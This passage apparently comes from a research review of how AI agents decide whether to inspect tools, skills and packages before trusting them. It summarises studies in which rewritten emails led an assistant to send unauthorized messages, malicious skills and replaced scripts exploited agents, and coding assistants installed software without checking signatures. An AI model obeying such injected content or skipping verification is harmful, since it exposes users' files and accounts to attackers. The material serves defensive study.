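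The proof is short because the theorem assumes that the agent's entire observation of the two tools is the same. Two packages with different code don't meet that condition if the agent has read both in full. The agent might not understand the difference, but a better model could correct that failure of reasoning. The theorem applies when the agent can't see the difference, for example in what a remote server does with a file after receiving it. It also applies to AIR's skill, because an inspection made while the outside page was still harmless could have found exactly the same evidence for a skill whose publisher never intended to change that page.

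Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that such pairs need not exist in every deployment and that further verification can remove them. The agent may be able to tell which situation it is in by checking a trusted record of who wrote a message or by asking the user. They expect the problem to become more common as agents act more independently, because attackers can invent an open-ended range of situations and each kind of verification covers only some of them.

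The experiments support the practical concern more than the theorem. An automated attacker rewrote emails until an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a message that the user had not authorized. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The assistant could not check the emails' claims. It could have refused to act on any claim in an email, but then it would have ignored the true ones too.

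The 50% in the theorem is the chance of a mistake in one of the two situations, not the share of all decisions that go wrong. Suppose that one in 1,000 converters with identical evidence is malicious, with B at $10 and L at $1,000. The agent should use them all, since each is worth $8.99 on average. It will be wrong about every malicious converter, but those account for only 0.1% of its decisions.

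The theorem also considers one action at a time. An agent may be unable to tell two converters apart when deciding whether to run them with full access to a user's files and the network. But it doesn't need to tell them apart to run either one in a sandbox, on a copy of a single file and without network access, if that would be acceptable whichever is malicious.

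## How language models decide what to verify

The thresholds for inspecting a tool assume an agent that weighs the cost of a check against its expected benefit. A real agent's choices come from a language model and the software that runs it, which may not follow the formulas. In the evidence so far, several models buy tests that aren't worth the money when a prompt offers them at a stated price, but they almost never check something first when a user asks them to install it.

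### A benchmark with known right answers

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner, such as an adviser or a colleague who does part of a job. The model makes three decisions in each scenario, and its options can include relying on the partner, paying for a test, offering help or taking over. The prompt states every probability and cost, so a computer can calculate the best choice at each point.

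The calculation starts from the last decision and works backwards. If h is everything that has happened so far, the expected total cost of an action a is

Q(h, a) = expected cost of a now + Σₒ P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o)

Here o is the feedback the action might produce, and V is the lowest Q available at the next decision, or zero after the third decision.

In one scenario, a model has three jobs to complete, of types X, Y and X in that order. It can delegate each job to a partner for free, or pay for a backup that guarantees success but reveals nothing about the partner. For each job type, there is a 70% chance that the partner is in a good state and succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 30% of the time. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of redrawing the partner's state for X, with good and bad equally likely. On the final job, a failure costs 12 and the backup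 costs 3.5.

If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that X is in a good state rises to 87.5%, and the possible software change then lowers it to 72.5%. Delegating the final job would then cost 3.18 on average, less than the backup costs. If the partner fails, delegating the final job would cost 5.88 on average, so the model should buy the backup. Averaging over both outcomes and adding the other costs gives a total of 6.63 for delegating the first job and 7.54 for buying a backup.

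A model that bought the first backup would therefore have a regret of 0.91, which is the extra expected cost of that choice if the model made every later decision correctly. Because costs differ between scenarios, Chu and Huang divide each regret by the gap between the best and worst available actions, so that the best action scores 0% and the worst 100%.

| Model | All three decisions right | Average regret | Needless tests (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
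|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 3.7% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 1.2% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 3.0% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 6.7% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 8.0% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 5.2% | 14 | 5 |

Accuracy and regret rank the models differently, partly because any answer the scoring program couldn't read counted as wrong and ended the scenario. Judging by the number of decisions DeepSeek never reached, at least 41 of its 77 errors were unreadable answers, which aren't evidence of poor judgment.

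### Testing too much and too little

The last two columns of the table come from 74 scenarios in which the model first decides whether to pay to test one of two partners. Testing was worth the fee in 42 of them. In the other 32, the seven models together chose a needless test 48% of the time, while they skipped a useful test only 7% of the time.

Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have had no value even if they had been free, because no result could have improved the later decisions. In 107 of the 108, the models tested the partner who was staying rather than the one who might be replaced later. These tests weren't worth the fee, even though results about a partner who is staying remain relevant for longer.

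In one scenario, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test one of its sources. The result would reduce later losses by only 0.046 on average, less than a sixth of the fee. The expected total cost is 10.009 without the test and 10.262 with it. Six of the seven models bought the test. Gemini's came back positive and all its later choices were correct, so someone who checked only how it used the result would have missed that buying the test was a mistake.

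An agent choosing tools may do better to test too much than too little. A needless scan of the $10 converter wastes about 5 cents. With L at $5,000 and p at 0.16%, skipping a scan with SkillGate loses about $6 in expected value, as much as 120 needless scans would waste. This comparison changes if the check is a $10 human review, or if reading the files exposes the agent to prompt injection.

The models that bought too many tests still sometimes passed up chances to learn about their partners. In 15 other scenarios, the best first action has a slightly higher immediate cost but reveals something useful for later jobs. For example, a model planning a route can reserve the routes suggested by two advisers, at an immediate cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser, at 1.860. Reserving both reveals only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right,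 which lowers the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the option with the lower immediate cost in 14 of the 15 scenarios.

Seven of those scenarios have a close counterpart in which the model can buy an explicit audit instead. Sonnet correctly bought the audit in all seven, but it chose wrongly in all seven originals. It seems to respond more to whether an option is presented as a check than to the value of the information. This explanation doesn't fit Claude Haiku 4.5, which bought only one of the seven audits even though it ran many needless tests elsewhere.

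Sonnet and Gemini also bought too much protection in a scenario about contracts. The best choice was the ordinary contract if a partner passed a quality check and a more expensive performance contract if the partner failed. Both models chose the performance contract after a pass and an even more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. They adjusted to the evidence in the right direction but started out too cautious.

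These results are only indirect evidence about tools. The benchmark supplies the probabilities and costs that an agent would have to estimate, and its partners fail at random, not deliberately. The models read no files, and each ran each scenario only once. The benchmark therefore tests whether models can plan with known risks, which is the easier part of deciding whether to inspect a skill from an unknown author.

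### Giving models the numbers

Chu and Huang also tested whether models would do better if the probabilities were calculated for them. In 24 scenarios, they added the exact current probabilities of the partner's possible states to each prompt. They compared 396 pairs of decisions that had the same history and readable answers both with and without the added probabilities. With them, the models corrected 18 errors and made 10 new ones. Haiku accounted for six of the corrections and five of the new errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had made no errors in these scenarios without the probabilities, made one with them.

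Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, found a much larger effect. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, a version of the Pandora's box problem in which one of three boxes holds a prize and each check shrinks the final reward by a known factor. The model followed the best policy in 94% of cases when the prompt included each box's probability, and in 23% when it didn't. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, the probabilities didn't help, and the model followed the best policy in 20% of cases.

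The two findings are compatible. Chu and Huang's prompts already contained everything needed to calculate the probabilities, so stating them added no information. Qwen3-8B couldn't tell which box was the best bet without the probabilities, so its 23% isn't a fair measure of its reasoning. An agent choosing a tool from a registry is usually in Qwen3-8B's position. It doesn't know the base rate or how often a scanner makes mistakes, so even rough estimates could help.

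Ding and colleagues also tested a more realistic task in which the model had to load a data file without knowing its format. It could test one feature of the format or run its code to see whether it worked, and each option carried a penalty. Without estimates of the likely format, the model always tested first, even when running the code carried the smaller penalty. Training it with rewards that included these penalties didn't change this. When a separate predictor supplied estimates based on the file's name, the model began to adjust to the penalties, but the trained model's average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268.

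A program can also make the comparison instead of the model. The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built uses one to decide whether to ask its user a question. It keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants. For each possible question, it simulates possible answers, updates the weights and estimates how much better its best action would then be.

On household tasks, this assistant satisfied about six percentage points more of the users' preferences than one that always asked. On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, two methods that tried to reduce uncertainty rather than improve the answer were about as accurate as this assistant but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Letting the model decide whether to ask through its ordinary reasoning worked less well. With more reasoning effort, the models asked for fewer clarifications, and their answers didn't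 consistently improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that models use the extra reasoning to polish an answer instead of considering whether a question would help.

That is good evidence that explicit calculation improves decisions about when to seek information, although the method looks only one step ahead and its simulated users answer honestly, which a malicious publisher would not do. The calculation is much simpler for tools. Once an agent's software has estimates of p, B, L, c, d and f, it can compute the gain formula in one line of code, but good estimates are hard to get.

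### What deployed agents check

In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the code of 11 open-source agents in September 2026 to find out what happens between loading a skill and acting on it. Eight of the agents had more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity.

| Check | Agents with it (of 11) | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate filtering of the skill's instructions | 0 | |
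| Tracking whether the skill or the user suggested an action | 0 | |
| Cleaning up names and descriptions | 4 | Protects the prompt's format, not its meaning |
| Scan at installation | 2 | One ignores SKILL.md; the other only matches fixed patterns |
| Pattern check on commands | 3 | Ignores where the command came from |
| Approval rules that users can configure | 8 | Some actions bypass the rules or fall outside them |
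| Sandbox switched on by default | 0 | One agent does isolate the code it executes |

When these agents consider a skill's origin, they use it to skip approval. Three automatically approve certain actions or programs because they came with an installed skill. Under the decision model, tools from an unknown publisher have a higher p, so their origin is a reason to require approval.

The researchers confirmed 104 weaknesses by running test skills with harmless payloads, mostly in permissive settings and always with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. They then repeated the applicable tests on the eight agents with approval rules, using the strictest settings that still allowed unattended work. There, 31 of 89 weaknesses remained exploitable, so approval stopped most of these attacks, but only for users who had turned it on.

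*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 popular open-source programs and developer kits that connect agents to MCP servers, and found that 32 had no approval step by default. Developers chose these defaults, so they aren't evidence that the models themselves undervalue checking.

### Why models install without checking

Shan (2026) tested the models more directly in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*. Shan gave coding assistants copies of six real research-software projects and asked them to install the software. Most copies included files that help verify where software came from, such as a digital signature or a signed record of how it was built. Some of the signatures came from the wrong identity, as they would in a forgery.

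In 1,344 trials with such files, assistants opened one before installing in only eight, all with Claude Sonnet 5. No assistant ran a command to verify one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made every testing decision correctly in Chu and Huang's benchmark, opened none in the 36 trials where it had the chance. An approval step made no clear difference, but a script granted every request, so Shan didn't test what happens when a person refuses.

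Skipping the check may sometimes have been reasonable. The assistants worked in disposable containers without network access, where a malicious package could have done little damage, though they may not have considered this. A valid signature also shows only who published a package, not whether it is safe. But careful calculation seems unlikely to explain why Sonnet bought 29 of 32 needless tests in one setting and checked almost nothing in the other.

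I think the main reason is that the benchmark lists the test as an option, while a request to install software doesn't mention checking. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, found that models that install a harmful package without comment can detect the problem when asked. Sonnet's choices in the paired scenarios also fit this explanation: it bought information sold as an audit but ignored the same kind of information when it came from ordinary work.

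Instructions may also discourage checking. In simulated public-service work, *Read and Ignore* (2026) found that agents under instruction acted without reading files, whereas agents with discretion read them but did not act. This is weak evidence, because the study measured reading with only two files. The audit of 11 agents also hints at this effect. When the researchers pasted the text of their test skills into an ordinary message instead of installing the skills, only 33 of the 104 attacks still worked. The models rarely refused the pasted text outright, but they followed it less closely than an installed skill, which the agent's software presents as the procedure for the task.

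Skills are also designed so that agents usually run scripts without reading them. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) advises reading a third-party skill in full before using it, but the ordinary loading process doesn't include that step.

If the models can verify tools but usually don't, a reminder should help. Bagmar and Saraf report that a short security prompt, combined with an automatic check of package names, sources and versions before installation, closed most of the gap. Shan likewise recommends building verification into the software that runs the model. Paying for a more capable model didn't help in those trials. Claude Fable 5 cost about $1.00 per trial, ten times as much as Sonnet, and opened no verification files in 50 trials.

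### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have let agents decide how much of an unfamiliar tool to read before trusting it, and then compared their choices with the costs and risks. Several come close:

- **Reading in order to use a skill.** *Skill-Use* (2026) tests agents under the usual staged loading, but it scores how well they use a skill. In *OpenSkillEval* (2026), agents opened the instruction file in about 48% of cases, and in 94% when told to use the skill. They were looking for help with a task, so neither figure measures caution.
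- **A fixed number of test calls.** Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, studied tools that behave well until a hidden condition is met. The defender always made three test calls before deciding whether to go ahead, so it never had to decide how many were worth making.
- **Scripts that an agent could have read.** In some tests in Yang, Bibi and colleagues' *APEX-Harm* (2026), a user asks an agent to run a helper script that an attacker has replaced. These attacks succeeded 81% to 84% of the time on average across 12 models. The agents could have opened the script first, but the main measures cover the attack's success and the quality of the work, not how often an agent looked.

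The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could offer agents the same file converter at several stated base rates (p), losses (L) and reading costs (c), without mentioning inspection, and record which files they opened. If the agents were weighing costs and benefits, they would start reading at about p = c/L, and a tenfold increase in the possible loss would cut that threshold to a tenth. A second version could list inspection as an option, and comparing the two would show how much of the over-testing in Chu and Huang's benchmark comes from listing it.
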